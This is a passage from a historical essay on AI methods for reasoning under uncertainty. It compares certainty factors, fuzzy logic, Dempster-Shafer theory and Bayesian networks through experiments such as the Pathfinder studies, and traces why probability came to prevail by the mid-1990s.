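They tried this on rules for diagnosing nuclear reactor accidents. The rules linked ten observations to four kinds of accident through four intermediate conclusions. The table gives the average squared difference from the correct probability in one of their four test cases. The other three gave similar results.

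| Method | Intermediate conclusions | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logic | 0.141 | 0.052 |
| Certainty factors | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 0.088 | 0.127 |
| Probability, assuming independence | 0.011 | 0.122 |

Fuzzy logic and certainty factors both gave answers that were too extreme. Surprisingly, the method in the last row, which used probabilities but assumed independence throughout, came closest on the intermediate conclusions but did much worse than fuzzy logic or certainty factors on the accidents themselves. Using probabilities clearly did not guarantee a good approximation. One possible reason for the poor result is that the rules made two simultaneous accidents unlikely, which a method that assumes independence cannot represent.

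Wise and Henrion recognised that the Dempster-Shafer result reveals little about the theory. Belief counts only evidence that proves a claim, so evidence that leaves any chance the claim is false adds nothing to it. For example, Fred's report about slippery streets justified a belief of 0.8, but the belief falls to 0 if there is even a tiny chance that he spoke truthfully but misheard the question. A sensible user would count mishearing as one more way for Fred to be unreliable, which would lower the belief only slightly.

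The standard of comparison also favours probability, because any departure from probability counts as an error. Someone who thinks a fuzzy degree is not a probability would reject the comparison at the third step. The comparison is fairer to certainty factors, which MYCIN's builders had meant as an approximation to probabilistic reasoning.

Other researchers ran similar tests. Yadrick, Perrin and Vaughan, in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, calculated PROSPECTOR's rule strengths from known probabilities in many computer-generated networks, so that human misjudgment could not affect the result. Henrion's 1986 paper summarises several more tests. Richard Tong and colleagues tried twelve versions of the fuzzy formulas on one set of rules, and all those that responded smoothly to changes did reasonably well. Wise compared six methods on thirty small sets of rules. Each method worked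 well on some sets but not all, and a few results were worse than random guesses.

### Three methods in Pathfinder

These tests used artificial cases, but Heckerman's 1988 study used tissue from real patients and Pathfinder, the program for lymph node diseases. General pathologists find these diseases hard to diagnose. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change up to 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases.

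The Pathfinder team first used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, and its expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, thought the program performed fairly well. The team then switched to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After a few cases, he asked what they had done to the program and called it "fantastic."

For the formal comparison, Heckerman gave three methods the same numbers, which were the prior probability of each of 51 diseases and Nathwani's estimates of how often each feature occurs in each disease:

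- Simple Bayes treated the features as conditionally independent given each disease.
- Odds-likelihood updating multiplied likelihood ratios, as certainty factors do in Heckerman's reinterpretation, and so also assumed independence among patients without the disease. The results did not sum to 1, so the program rescaled them.
- The Dempster-Shafer-inspired method considered each disease separately. For every feature, it gave the disease a mass equal to its probability after that feature alone, and it combined the masses by the formula x + y − xy.

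Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis appearing twice. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and listed the features. Nathwani saw only the list, so he had the same information as the program. He stated his probabilities, rated the three methods' results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced which result, and then stated his probabilities again. The gold standard was the diagnosis that would be best for the patient according to his second set of probabilities.

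Some diagnostic errors are much worse than others. A patient whose viral infection is mistaken for cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection delays treatment, and by the time the error is discovered, the chance of a cure has fallen from 90% to below 20%.

Heckerman therefore measured mistakes in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. For each pair of disease and diagnosis, Nathwani imagined being the patient and said what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy instead. For minor harms, he said how much he would pay to avoid them. His other answers implied that he valued a micromort at $10, so the $100 he would pay to avoid the antibiotics equaled 10 micromorts. There were 2,601 pairs, but grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced them to 676. The work took about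 20 hours.

Two cases dropped out, which left 24:

| Method | Cases with the gold-standard diagnosis | Average loss (micromorts) | Average rating (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Dempster-Shafer-inspired method | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

The averages give more weight to common diseases. Compared with simple Bayes, the Dempster-Shafer-inspired method added a risk for the patient equivalent to about a 1 in 100 chance of death. The losses varied greatly from case to case, but the difference between the methods was statistically significant.

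Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating had the same loss because their different probabilities led to equally good diagnoses. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook. Nathwani still preferred simple Bayes, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.07).

The two sets of probabilities differed because of the extra independence assumption. Suppose three diseases are equally likely at first, and a certain kind of feature appears in 80% of patients with the first, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. After ten such features, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. Odds-likelihood updating gives it only 0.57, because each feature also counts as evidence for the second disease, where it is more common than the average for the other two. In five cases, however, Nathwani preferred the more cautious answer. Simple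 Bayes had counted related features as separate evidence, which made its probabilities too extreme, and the error from the extra assumption partly offset this.

The third method ignored evidence against a disease, because a feature that ruled out the disease gave it a mass of zero, which left the belief in it unchanged. The method also counted the prior again with every feature. If a disease has a prior of 0.05 and twenty features have no bearing on it, the formula raises the belief in it to 0.64 before rescaling.

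Neither defect is part of Dempster-Shafer theory itself, which can put mass on "not hepatitis", as in the jaundice example. Heckerman called the method naive and offered it as a warning of what novices could produce from a confusing literature. A later teaching slide, *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, omits this caveat and reports that simple Bayes did considerably better than "Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions", which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

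The results also call for caution because the probabilities, the values placed on mistakes, the ratings and the gold standard all came from one person. Heckerman warned against applying the results to other fields, and claimed only that the choice of method can matter in a real system. He also removed the two missing cases, which a doctor using the program could not have done. He removed them because Nathwani found the lists of features confusing and because simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating had given every disease a probability of zero. A disease gets a zero when an expert says that a feature never occurs in it and a patient then has that feature.

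### Simple Bayes against a network

The team later built a Bayesian network for Pathfinder that represented which features depended on one another. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared it with the simple Bayes version on 53 referred cases. Nathwani again rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. The network scored about one point higher on the scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.007). The scores differed by more than 1.5 points in fifteen cases, and the network scored higher in twelve of them.

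Heckerman and Nathwani then looked for the cause in each of these fifteen cases. The network had gained directly in only three of the twelve, where the patient had features that depended on one another. In five more, the network helped by making the questions easier for Nathwani to answer. For simple Bayes, he had estimated the colour of the material inside certain large cells for each disease, which meant averaging over several types of cell in his head. For the network, he estimated it for each type separately, and his answers were better.

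Nathwani had also learned from the earlier version's mistakes. He had said that certain clusters of cells never occurred in most of the diseases, then noticed some during the first evaluation and watched for them over the following year. Part of the improvement therefore came from a better-informed expert, not the network. One of the network's three failures was a clerical error of a kind that simple Bayes avoids. After someone changes a probability from zero, the expert may need to fill in a table that previously did not matter, and can easily forget to do so.

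The network took about 85 hours to build, compared with 48 for simple Bayes. It contained 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of them, and software calculated the rest. Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the benefit to patients justified the extra work. According to lecture slides by Daphne Koller, a computer scientist at Stanford, the network matched a panel of experts in 50 of the 53 cases, only three more than simple Bayes.

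### Sixty volunteers and a faulty machine

Supporters of certainty factors could reply that an inaccurate formula is still worth using if people find it natural. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 1989) tested this with 60 volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. The volunteers first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. They guessed whether it was working, saw the answer, and continued until they were right about 85% of the time. The machine was faulty in 10% of cases when both readings were normal, 20% when one was high, and 90% when both were high, but nobody told the volunteers these rates.

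Ten volunteers then used each of six methods to build a small expert system. They adjusted it until they were satisfied, and the researchers ran it on thirty new cases. One of the methods was EMYCIN, which is MYCIN without its medical rules. The table shows the proportion of correct diagnoses:

| Method | Readings agree | Readings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
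| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Simplified probability | 0.87 | 0.74 |

When the readings conflicted, the machine was working 80% of the time, so a program that always answered "working" would be expected to beat all six methods on those cases.

The EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR groups understood the machine as well as the others during training, but they made their rules too strong. For example, a volunteer might write one rule for a high temperature and another for a high pressure, each with a strength of 0.7. EMYCIN combines them into 0.91, which seems right when both readings are high. But a single high reading then gives 0.7, although the machine is usually working.

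Both methods also allowed a rule for the two readings together, which would have solved the problem. Vaughan and colleagues concluded that people found it hard to see how their rules affected one another. Systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those without.

Simplified probability seems to have done well because it asked volunteers for a separate number for each of the four combinations of readings, rather than because it used probabilities. Those volunteers did not have to anticipate how separate rules would interact. The regression group also estimated probabilities, but only three, and did slightly worse than the fuzzy and Dempster-Shafer groups. Asking for every combination would be impractical with many sensors. The statistical tests singled out only EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR, so the order of the other four methods is uncertain.

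At least one volunteer using each method built a very accurate system, so skill could make up for a difficult method. Shimon Schocken of the Wharton School similarly argued in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems* that experienced builders add intermediate conclusions to their rules until the remaining pieces of evidence are roughly independent. This could explain why some systems with certainty factors performed impressively even though the theory behind certainty factors covered few real problems.

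### The apple orchard

Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, compared a rule-based system and a Bayesian network built from the same expert's knowledge. The task was to diagnose root damage in apple trees and choose a treatment. The expert was a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years.

Henrion describes the network in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*. It had about 30 variables, and drawing the first version took roughly a day of interviews. The expert usually described each probability in words, such as "unlikely", before choosing an approximate number.

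Checking for independence also revealed knowledge the expert had not mentioned. The first graph showed cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as separate effects of the recorded weather. The expert realised that the reports would still be evidence about damage in the orchard even if the weather records were known. The graph lacked a variable for whether cold damage had actually occurred in the region, and adding it solved the problem.

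When they tried the network on typical orchards, it gave a fungicide treatment a much lower value than the expert had. The expert went through the network's reasoning and decided that the network was right. A system designed to reproduce the expert's judgments would have reproduced the mistake. Nobody treated any trees to check, so the experiment shows that the expert changed their mind but doesn't establish that the network gave better advice.

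The orchard example also shows when exact numbers matter. Suppose the weather makes cold damage in the region 95% probable, but nobody has reported any. The expert thought there was a 2.5% chance of hearing no reports if there was damage, and a 95% chance if there was none. The probability of damage then falls to 0.33. If the 2.5% were 10%, the probability would be 0.67. Rounding the 2.5% to zero, as Clancey and Cooper's coarser scales would have done, would rule out damage. MYCIN's tolerance of rounding therefore can't be assumed for problems in which strong pieces of evidence conflict.

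Vaughan and colleagues objected that a study of one expert cannot separate the effect of the method from the expert's preferences or how the interviews went. Kalagnanam and Henrion ran a related experiment with several mechanics' rules for finding faults in motorcycle engines. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, they found that choosing each test by probability and cost, rather than by the mechanics' rules, reduced the expected cost of a diagnosis by 14%. This supports using probability in decisions, but the experiment did not compare probability with another way of representing uncertainty.

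These experiments refute the claim that the choice of method never matters, and they make a fairly strong case against assigning a single strength to each separate rule. The case against fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory is much weaker. None of the experiments compared a Bayesian network with a program built by a specialist in either method and judged both by the patients' true diagnoses.

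## Meetings, software and the move to data

Few AI researchers working on uncertainty defended probability in 1984, but most used it by the mid-1990s. They chose it without waiting for a decisive experiment. Conference programmes, textbooks and memoirs show fairly well when opinion changed, but they are weaker evidence of why, partly because many of the writers had taken a side.

### The vote against probability

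Ray Solomonoff had argued for using probability in AI since the 1950s. In his lecture *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, he recalled that in about 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) voted at its annual meeting that "probability was in no way relevant to Artificial Intelligence". A protest group formed and held its own workshop the next year. The lecture appeared in print in 2003, almost twenty years after the event, and a 2007 blog post, *Funny AI history fact*, repeated the story.

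The 1984 AAAI meeting in Austin, Texas, scheduled a 90-minute panel on managing uncertainty, according to the advance programme posted by Allen (1984) in *AAAI 84 schedule*. Ronald Yager was to chair it, with Paul Cohen, Jon Doyle, John Lowrance, Judea Pearl, Glenn Shafer and Lotfi Zadeh as the speakers. The programme lists no vote, but it came out six weeks before the meeting, so it cannot show whether one took place.

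Better evidence comes from the programme note for the 1985 workshop, quoted at length in Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). The organisers wrote that the Austin panel had provoked them into holding the workshop. They said some speakers had implied that uncertainty needs more than one number, and others had wanted no numbers at all. Apart from "a valiant rearguard defense by Judea Pearl", everyone had agreed that probability was either misguided or inadequate. The organisers were outraged and had every reason to mention a vote, but the quoted passages contain no mention of one. The "vote" was therefore probably the panel's agreement, which became a formal decision as people retold the story, though someone may have called for a show of hands that nobody wrote down.

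The agreement was unsurprising because AAAI had invited supporters of different approaches. Pearl was the only speaker known for defending ordinary probability, so he would have been outnumbered whatever the audience thought. Lowrance and Shafer worked on belief functions, Zadeh on fuzzy logic, and Cohen and Doyle on recording reasons instead of numbers.

### A separate workshop

The first Workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) met in Los Angeles in July 1985. According to the usual account, which Parsons (1994) gives in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, its founders felt that other AI researchers were not giving probability a fair hearing, because most assumed that probabilistic methods needed too much data and computation for realistic problems. Parsons did not belong to the probability camp, which makes this account more convincing. Tod Levitt, a later chairman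 of the meeting, wrote in a comment under the 2007 blog post that John Lemmer and Peter Cheeseman organised the split from AAAI.

The complaint of unfair treatment was only partly justified. Pearl had published regularly at AI conferences since the late 1970s, and both he and Lowrance sat on the committee that chose the papers for Austin. AAAI also rejected a paper by Shafer on belief functions that year. Shafer was not surprised, because the paper hardly resembled computer science. But Hector Geffner, a former student of Pearl's, remembers that Pearl felt very much an outsider, even at his own university.

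The organisers let their opponents take part. ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers from the first workshop. Of their titles, 19 contain "probability" or a related word, two mention Dempster-Shafer theory, and only one, that of Cheeseman's attack on fuzzy logic, contains "fuzzy". Titles are a rough guide, because the 19 include Zadeh's argument that probability was insufficient and a paper by Shafer. Two other papers were about search in game-playing programs.

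The rival methods still had a substantial place at the 1988 workshop in Minnesota. Levitt reported in *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* that speakers there compared probability with belief functions and combined belief functions with fuzzy sets. Many of them, whatever their method, now drew their problems as influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for decisions and for the value of the results. Jain and Agogino did so for a fuzzy method, and Shenoy and Shafer for belief functions. The graph was therefore more widely accepted than the probabilities usually used with it.

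By 1993 the balance had shifted towards probability. Parsons, reporting on that year's conference in Washington, describes Ross Shachter's tutorial on belief networks and influence diagrams as orthodox for the meeting, and Didier Dubois's tutorial on fuzzy sets and possibility theory as covering one of the main alternatives. The organisers accepted 56 of the 125 papers submitted. Some still dealt with belief functions, possibility theory or qualitative reasoning, but much of the programme was about improving probabilistic methods.

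Parsons thought the two sides had learned to respect each other by the end of the 1980s. But from conversations he overheard, he gathered that the supporters of probability believed everyone now accepted it as the only real method.

Neufeld (1997) wrote in *Directions in uncertainty reasoning* that researchers in the field had spent much of their time ten years earlier debating what uncertainty was and how to represent it, but now concentrated on probability and statistics, including ways to build models from data.

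The workshop gave supporters of probability a yearly chance to publish and answer objections. This helps to explain how a scattered minority became a research community, but not why other AI researchers came to agree with it. The changing mix of papers at the workshop also exaggerates the number of converts to probability. Many Europeans sent their work to another conference, Information Processing and Management of Uncertainty, which met in Europe every two years, and some supporters of rival methods had left the workshop without changing their minds.

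### Stanford changes its method

The Stanford researchers who had developed certainty factors changed their minds in two stages. Shafer believes his 1976 book was circulating among AI researchers at Stanford by the end of the 1970s, probably through Patrick Suppes, Amos Tversky, Zadeh and his own stay there in 1978–1979. Gordon and Shortliffe then proposed Dempster-Shafer theory as a better fit for MYCIN's problem, and published their approximate method for trees of diseases in 1985.

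David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, from a younger generation at Stanford, turned the group back towards probability. At the first UAI workshop, Heckerman (1985) presented *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, which analysed the hidden assumptions in MYCIN's method. He showed that, besides the independence conditions, the method requires the rules to form a tree, so that no piece of evidence can reach a conclusion by two routes. He added that practical applications rarely satisfy these assumptions. The Pathfinder team, which included both men, moved from a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory to simple Bayes and then to a Bayesian network.

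In 1992 Heckerman and Shortliffe made the case for moving from certainty factors to belief networks, which they described as similar to the certainty-factor model but with a firm basis in probability theory. They called belief networks a promising approach to building practical expert systems. Shortliffe had helped to invent certainty factors, so his co-authorship is unusually good evidence that argument and experience could change a researcher's mind. He had also known about many of the problems since 1976, but had no practical replacement then.

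Most users of certainty factors did not follow him at once. Heckerman and Shortliffe described the method as commonly used. Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages*, reported that many commercial programs for building expert systems included versions of certainty factors or of PROSPECTOR's method. The change at Stanford is therefore better evidence about researchers who had studied the problem closely than about people who bought a program and used whatever method came with it.

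### Books and programs

Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, brought together his work on networks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Communications of the ACM column, credits Pearl's networks with converting leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps "within just a few years". Russell was well placed to see this change, but he also had a stake in it because he helped to teach the new approach to students.

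His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, appeared in 1995 and quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world. It describes AI as the design of agents that choose actions. The most capable agents estimate the probabilities of different outcomes and pick the action with the best expected result. Probability is therefore central to the book, and Neufeld notes that several chapters dealt with Bayesian networks. Students who learned AI from it would have met these networks as an ordinary part of the subject. Specialists had already been moving towards probability for years by 1995, so the textbook can explain how their view spread and lasted, but not how they reached it.

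Software also made networks easier to adopt. The best-known program, HUGIN, came about partly through a chance meeting. David Spiegelhalter, writing in the same volume as Nilsson, recalls telling Steffen Lauritzen at a statistical society's anniversary in April 1984 that Lauritzen's work on graphs was fundamentally important to AI. Lauritzen seemed doubtful but invited him to Aalborg in Denmark, where a team in the same department was already studying uncertainty in expert systems. The team showed Spiegelhalter two papers by Pearl he had not known about. His collaboration with Lauritzen led to their 1988 method for networks with loops. The Aalborg team built HUGIN around that kind of calculation and founded a company in 1989 to sell it.

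With such a program, a user could draw a graph, fill in the tables and enter the facts of a case without knowing how to arrange the variables into clusters. Another program, Shachter's DAVID, handled influence diagrams on a Macintosh and appears in ML Anthology's list for the 1986 workshop. Heckerman and Horvitz demonstrated Intellipath, a commercial version of Pathfinder for personal computers, at the 1988 meeting.

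Good software alone does not explain the outcome, however, because software for certainty factors had a lead of about ten years. EMYCIN had let people build systems with certainty factors since the late 1970s, and many commercial products had followed its example.

Microsoft brought Bayesian networks to many more users. Heckerman, Horvitz and Jack Breese, who had worked with Horvitz on the 1991 survey of decision analysis and expert systems, joined the company's research laboratory in the early 1990s. Windows 95 included printing troubleshooters that used Bayesian networks, and the group's research contributed to the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip in Office 97. The hiring shows that a large company thought the method worth paying for, and it gave several leading researchers a secure place to work. But the products came too late to have caused the change in opinion among specialists,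 and few of their users knew that a network was involved.

### Learning a network from data

The early networks, like the rule-based systems, depended on long interviews with experts. In 1992 Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a method for building a network from a database instead.

If the graph is already known, the probabilities come mainly from counting. If four of five patients with a fever also have a rash, an estimate of the probability of a rash given a fever is 4/5. Cooper and Herskovits assumed, before counting, that every value of the probability is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary fever patient with a rash and one without. The estimate is then 5/7, or about 0.71. This prevents an estimate of zero when a combination happens to be missing from the records.

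Choosing the graph is harder. Their method asks how probable each graph makes the whole set of records. For a yes-or-no variable with a single unknown probability, the chance of a particular sequence of *a* yeses and *b* noes is

a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

where *a*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of ten patients have a fever. Four of these have a rash, as does one of the five without a fever. If the graph has no arrow from fever to rash, one probability has to cover all ten patients, and the formula gives 5! × 5! / 11!, or 1 in 2,772. If there is an arrow, each group has its own probability. The formula gives 1 in 30 for each group, and so 1 in 900 for both. The records are about three times as probable with the arrow.

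Adding an arrow improves the score only if the extra table predicts the records well enough to make up for the additional unknown number. If three of the patients with a fever and two of the others had a rash, the result with an arrow would be 1 in 3,600, and the simpler graph would score higher. For a variable with several parents, the program does one such calculation for each combination of the parents' values and multiplies the results.

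A program cannot try every graph, because even ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 of them. Cooper and Herskovits's search procedure, K2, requires the user to list the variables with causes before effects. It starts each variable with no parents, then repeatedly adds the earlier variable that most improves the score, stopping when no addition improves it. They tested K2 on 10,000 simulated cases from ALARM, a network of 37 variables and 46 arrows for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. K2 recovered 45 of the arrows and added one that was not in the original. The result was impressive, but the test was favourable because the data came from a Bayesian network and the program received a correct order.

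Heckerman, Dan Geiger and David Chickering showed in 1995 how to combine data with an expert's opinion. The expert supplies a starting network and says how many cases that opinion should count as. For instance, an expert who gives a symptom a probability of 0.8 and counts this judgment as ten cases is treated as having seen eight patients with the symptom and two without. If 50 of the next 100 patients have it, the new estimate is 58/110, or 0.53. The expert's estimate matters most when records are scarce, and a bad one does less harm as records accumulate. This was a practical answer to the problem the Leeds team had met when clinicians' estimates proved worse than hospital records.

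Records of this kind can show that two things are related without showing which causes the other. A graph with an arrow from fever to rash and one with the arrow reversed can represent exactly the same probabilities, so the score treats the two graphs alike unless the user has other reasons to prefer one.

Rival methods could also use data. Researchers could calculate certainty factors from likelihood ratios, learning programs already adjusted the numbers in fuzzy controllers, and Dempster had devised his theory for drawing conclusions from data. But probability made it unusually direct to go from records to a model, because researchers could use the same theory to estimate the numbers in the tables, compare graphs and calculate the diagnosis. Someone who computed certainty factors from a database would have needed the probabilities first, and would then have had little reason to discard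 them.

Researchers took up the idea quickly. At the 1993 conference, two of the three prize-winning student papers were about building networks from data. Neufeld reports that most of the papers in the uncertainty track of a 1997 AI conference in Florida dealt with inferring models from data. These methods arrived too late to explain why Shortliffe's group or the early UAI community turned to probability, but they gave researchers a strong reason to keep using it.

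Much of the move to data also began outside the dispute. According to the Communications of the ACM column, an IBM group led by Fred Jelinek developed speech recognition from the 1970s with hidden Markov models, which use the probabilities of one word following another to work out what a speaker said. The group trained its models on text that included 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. Statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in much of language processing by about 1992. IBM did not class the speech work as AI, so its success raised the standing of probability without anyone having compared probability with certainty factors or belief functions.

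### The market for expert systems

The 1984 meeting in Austin took place during an AI boom. The US defence research agency DARPA had just started a ten-year programme in machine intelligence, with $300 million for the first three years. Yet at another panel in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among his more experienced colleagues (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*).

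The slump followed within a few years. According to the Communications of the ACM column, sales fell, investors stopped funding AI companies, and research grants became harder to get. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and reached its lowest point in about 1999. Companies still used rule-based programs, but in the 1990s they called them "business logic". The column argues that researchers became more open to new approaches as they lost faith in the dominant ones.

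This could have helped probabilistic methods. Certainty factors were closely tied to rule-based systems, and a method that could learn from existing records looked more attractive when fewer customers would pay for months of interviews with experts. UAI also grew while AI as a whole was shrinking. It had outgrown its workshop format by 1988, and 151 people from 16 countries attended in 1993.

The slump cannot have started the revival of probability, though, because the first UAI workshop took place a year before the peak. It also does not explain why researchers chose probability in particular. Customers were disappointed with expert systems in general, and the column gives no evidence that the treatment of uncertainty was the reason. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and insect-like robots also attracted attention in the same period.

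Probability's supporters gained ground even though they had no obvious funding advantage over their rivals in the 1980s. Geffner recalls that Pearl's Cognitive Systems Laboratory was only a sign on a secretary's door, while another AI laboratory at the same university was lavishly funded. Yager, a supporter of fuzzy logic, became a programme officer at the National Science Foundation and telephoned Shafer unprompted to suggest that he apply for a larger grant. An Air Force grant paid for Shafer's month with the belief-function group at SRI in 1985.

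### Communities apart

Researchers on fuzzy logic and belief functions could publish outside UAI. The journal *Fuzzy Sets and Systems* began in 1978, with Zadeh's paper on possibility in its first volume. In 1984 Shafer attended the first International Conference on Fuzzy Information Processing in Hawaii at the invitation of Jim Bezdek, a fuzzy logic researcher. In 1987 Bezdek launched the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, which later became the leading outlet for work on belief functions.

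Most of that work took place in Europe. Philippe Smets, based in Brussels, developed his own version of the theory and brought its researchers together. Other leading groups worked in Paris and Switzerland. The field was large enough that its researchers used different terms. Shafer had written of committing belief, Smets wrote of transferring it, and Jürg Kohlas in Switzerland called his version a theory of hints.

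Separate journals helped these methods survive because researchers could publish without satisfying reviewers who thought probability was sufficient. The journals probably also reduced the pressure to answer outside criticism. This may explain why the two sides seemed to coexist so peacefully in 1993, and why each could think it had done well. It does not explain why general AI textbooks and conferences adopted probability instead of one of its rivals, because the supporters of probability had also started with their own meeting, and their methods still spread beyond it.

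By his own account, Shafer left the field for reasons that had little to do with losing an argument. By the late 1980s he felt he had said what he had to say about belief functions and was repeating himself. So many people now worked on them that he could no longer keep up, and many newcomers did not know what he and others had written five or ten years earlier. He could be out of date himself: when he submitted an old paper to Bezdek's journal, an exasperated referee complained that "Shafer only knows what Shafer has done", and he accepted the point.

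Shafer's interests had already shifted to the foundations of probability, which he wanted to rebuild from trees showing how events unfold over time. He and Pearl, who were friends, edited a collection of readings on uncertainty in 1990. During the rest of the decade he worked on causality and on a theory of probability based on betting games, and drifted away from AI. Belief functions lost their best-known advocate in American AI just as Bayesian networks were spreading. His departure can explain only a little of the outcome, because research on belief functions was growing faster at the time than he could follow.

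## Where each method survived after 1990

Most AI researchers who worked on uncertainty had adopted probability by the mid-1990s, but the other methods stayed in use. Controllers still used fuzzy logic. Certainty factors, belief functions and Bayesian networks also found users, who sometimes chose a method because it could express something that a single probability distribution cannot, and sometimes because it was convenient.

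### Certainty factors in rule-based software

Certainty factors survived mainly as an optional feature of tools for writing rules. In the 1990s the National Research Council of Canada released FuzzyCLIPS, an extension of NASA's rule language CLIPS that let programmers attach certainty factors to facts and rules and use fuzzy terms in the same program. A programmer could rank a few possible faults in a machine by giving each rule one number, without specifying prior probabilities.

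Certainty factors are a convenience, since Heckerman had shown that a consistent certainty factor is a likelihood ratio on a different scale, so probability can express the same information. Much of the later rule-based software did not need such numbers because its rules either applied or did not, as with a rule that blocks traffic from a listed address or refuses a loan to anyone under 18. The Communications of the ACM column notes that rule-based automation became central to network security as well as to business software.

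### Belief functions in auditing, intelligence and sensing

Glenn Shafer found a better fit for belief functions in accounting than he had in AI. At the University of Kansas, he, Prakash Shenoy and Raj Srivastava developed expert systems that used belief functions to combine audit evidence, with grants from a foundation funded by the accounting firm KPMG. Peter Gillett built another such system for an accounting firm. Shafer explains that little of an auditor's evidence comes from statistical samples, and that the main task is to combine evidence of different kinds.

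Suppose a customer's letter supports a recorded debt to degree 0.7 and a shipping record supports it to degree 0.6. If the two documents are independent, the belief that the debt is genuine is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.88. The belief that it is false is 0, because neither document is evidence of an error. A single probability of 0.88 would imply a 12% chance that the entry is false, so belief functions express something here that a single probability cannot. But an auditor who wants to know how likely an error is also needs some idea of how often such entries are false, as with Betty's report of the fallen tree.

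The most widely used Dempster-Shafer system came from John Lowrance, who had introduced the Californian laboratories to Shafer's book. His Structured Evidential Argumentation System asks intelligence analysts to answer questions on a graded scale and combines the answers by Dempster's rule, discounting doubtful sources. Shafer reported in 2016 that US federal intelligence agencies had deployed it widely. Much of its appeal is probably convenience, since a Bayesian network could include each source's reliability as a variable, but someone would have to estimate what an unreliable source tends to report.

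Engineers also use belief functions to combine readings from several sensors. A self-driving car may keep a map in which each square is either free or occupied. When a truck hides a square from view, all the mass goes on "free or occupied". If one sensor then supports "occupied" to degree 0.6 and another supports "free" to degree 0.1, Dempster's rule gives 0.57 to "occupied" and 0.04 to "free", and leaves 0.38 uncommitted. A single probability of 0.5 could mean either that no sensor has seen the square or that good sensors disagree about it. A program could also separate these cases by storing a probability and the number of observations behind it. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) takes a similar approach, using a neural network to estimate an amount of evidence for each class and converting it into beliefs.

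### Bayesian networks and their displacement

Bayesian networks lasted where people understood the causes well but had little data on the individual case. They are now used, for example, to identify human remains. In 2021 the police organisation INTERPOL launched I-Familia, a service that compares DNA from unidentified bodies with DNA from relatives of missing people. Its matching software, Bonaparte, treats a family tree as a Bayesian network, because a child's genes depend directly only on the parents' genes.

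At each tested site, a person has two variants, one from each parent. Suppose the remains share one variant with a missing man's father, that this variant makes up 5% of the variants at that site in the population, and that the other two variants differ from it and from each other. This result is five times as probable if the remains are the missing man's as if they are a stranger's. Ten independent sites like this would give a likelihood ratio of almost 10 million. The network is most useful when the parents are dead and only more distant relatives, such as a half-sister and a nephew, have given samples. The program then has to add up the probabilities over all the variants the parents could have had.

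In risk analysis, the Dutch transport ministry commissioned a model of aviation accidents called CATS, which researchers completed in the late 2000s. It combined technical failures and human errors in one Bayesian network, so an analyst could change a crew's level of fatigue and see the effect on the probability of an accident. The network represents a single probability distribution as a graph, which makes the distribution practical to build, check and calculate with.

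In most of AI, however, neural networks eventually became the dominant method. David Rumelhart, whose work on reading had inspired Pearl's message passing, also co-wrote a 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, a way to adjust the weights in a network with several layers. From 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines used neural networks from Bell Labs to recognise handwritten digits. According to the Communications of the ACM column, neural networks nevertheless remained marginal until the 2010s, when much more data and computing power became available.

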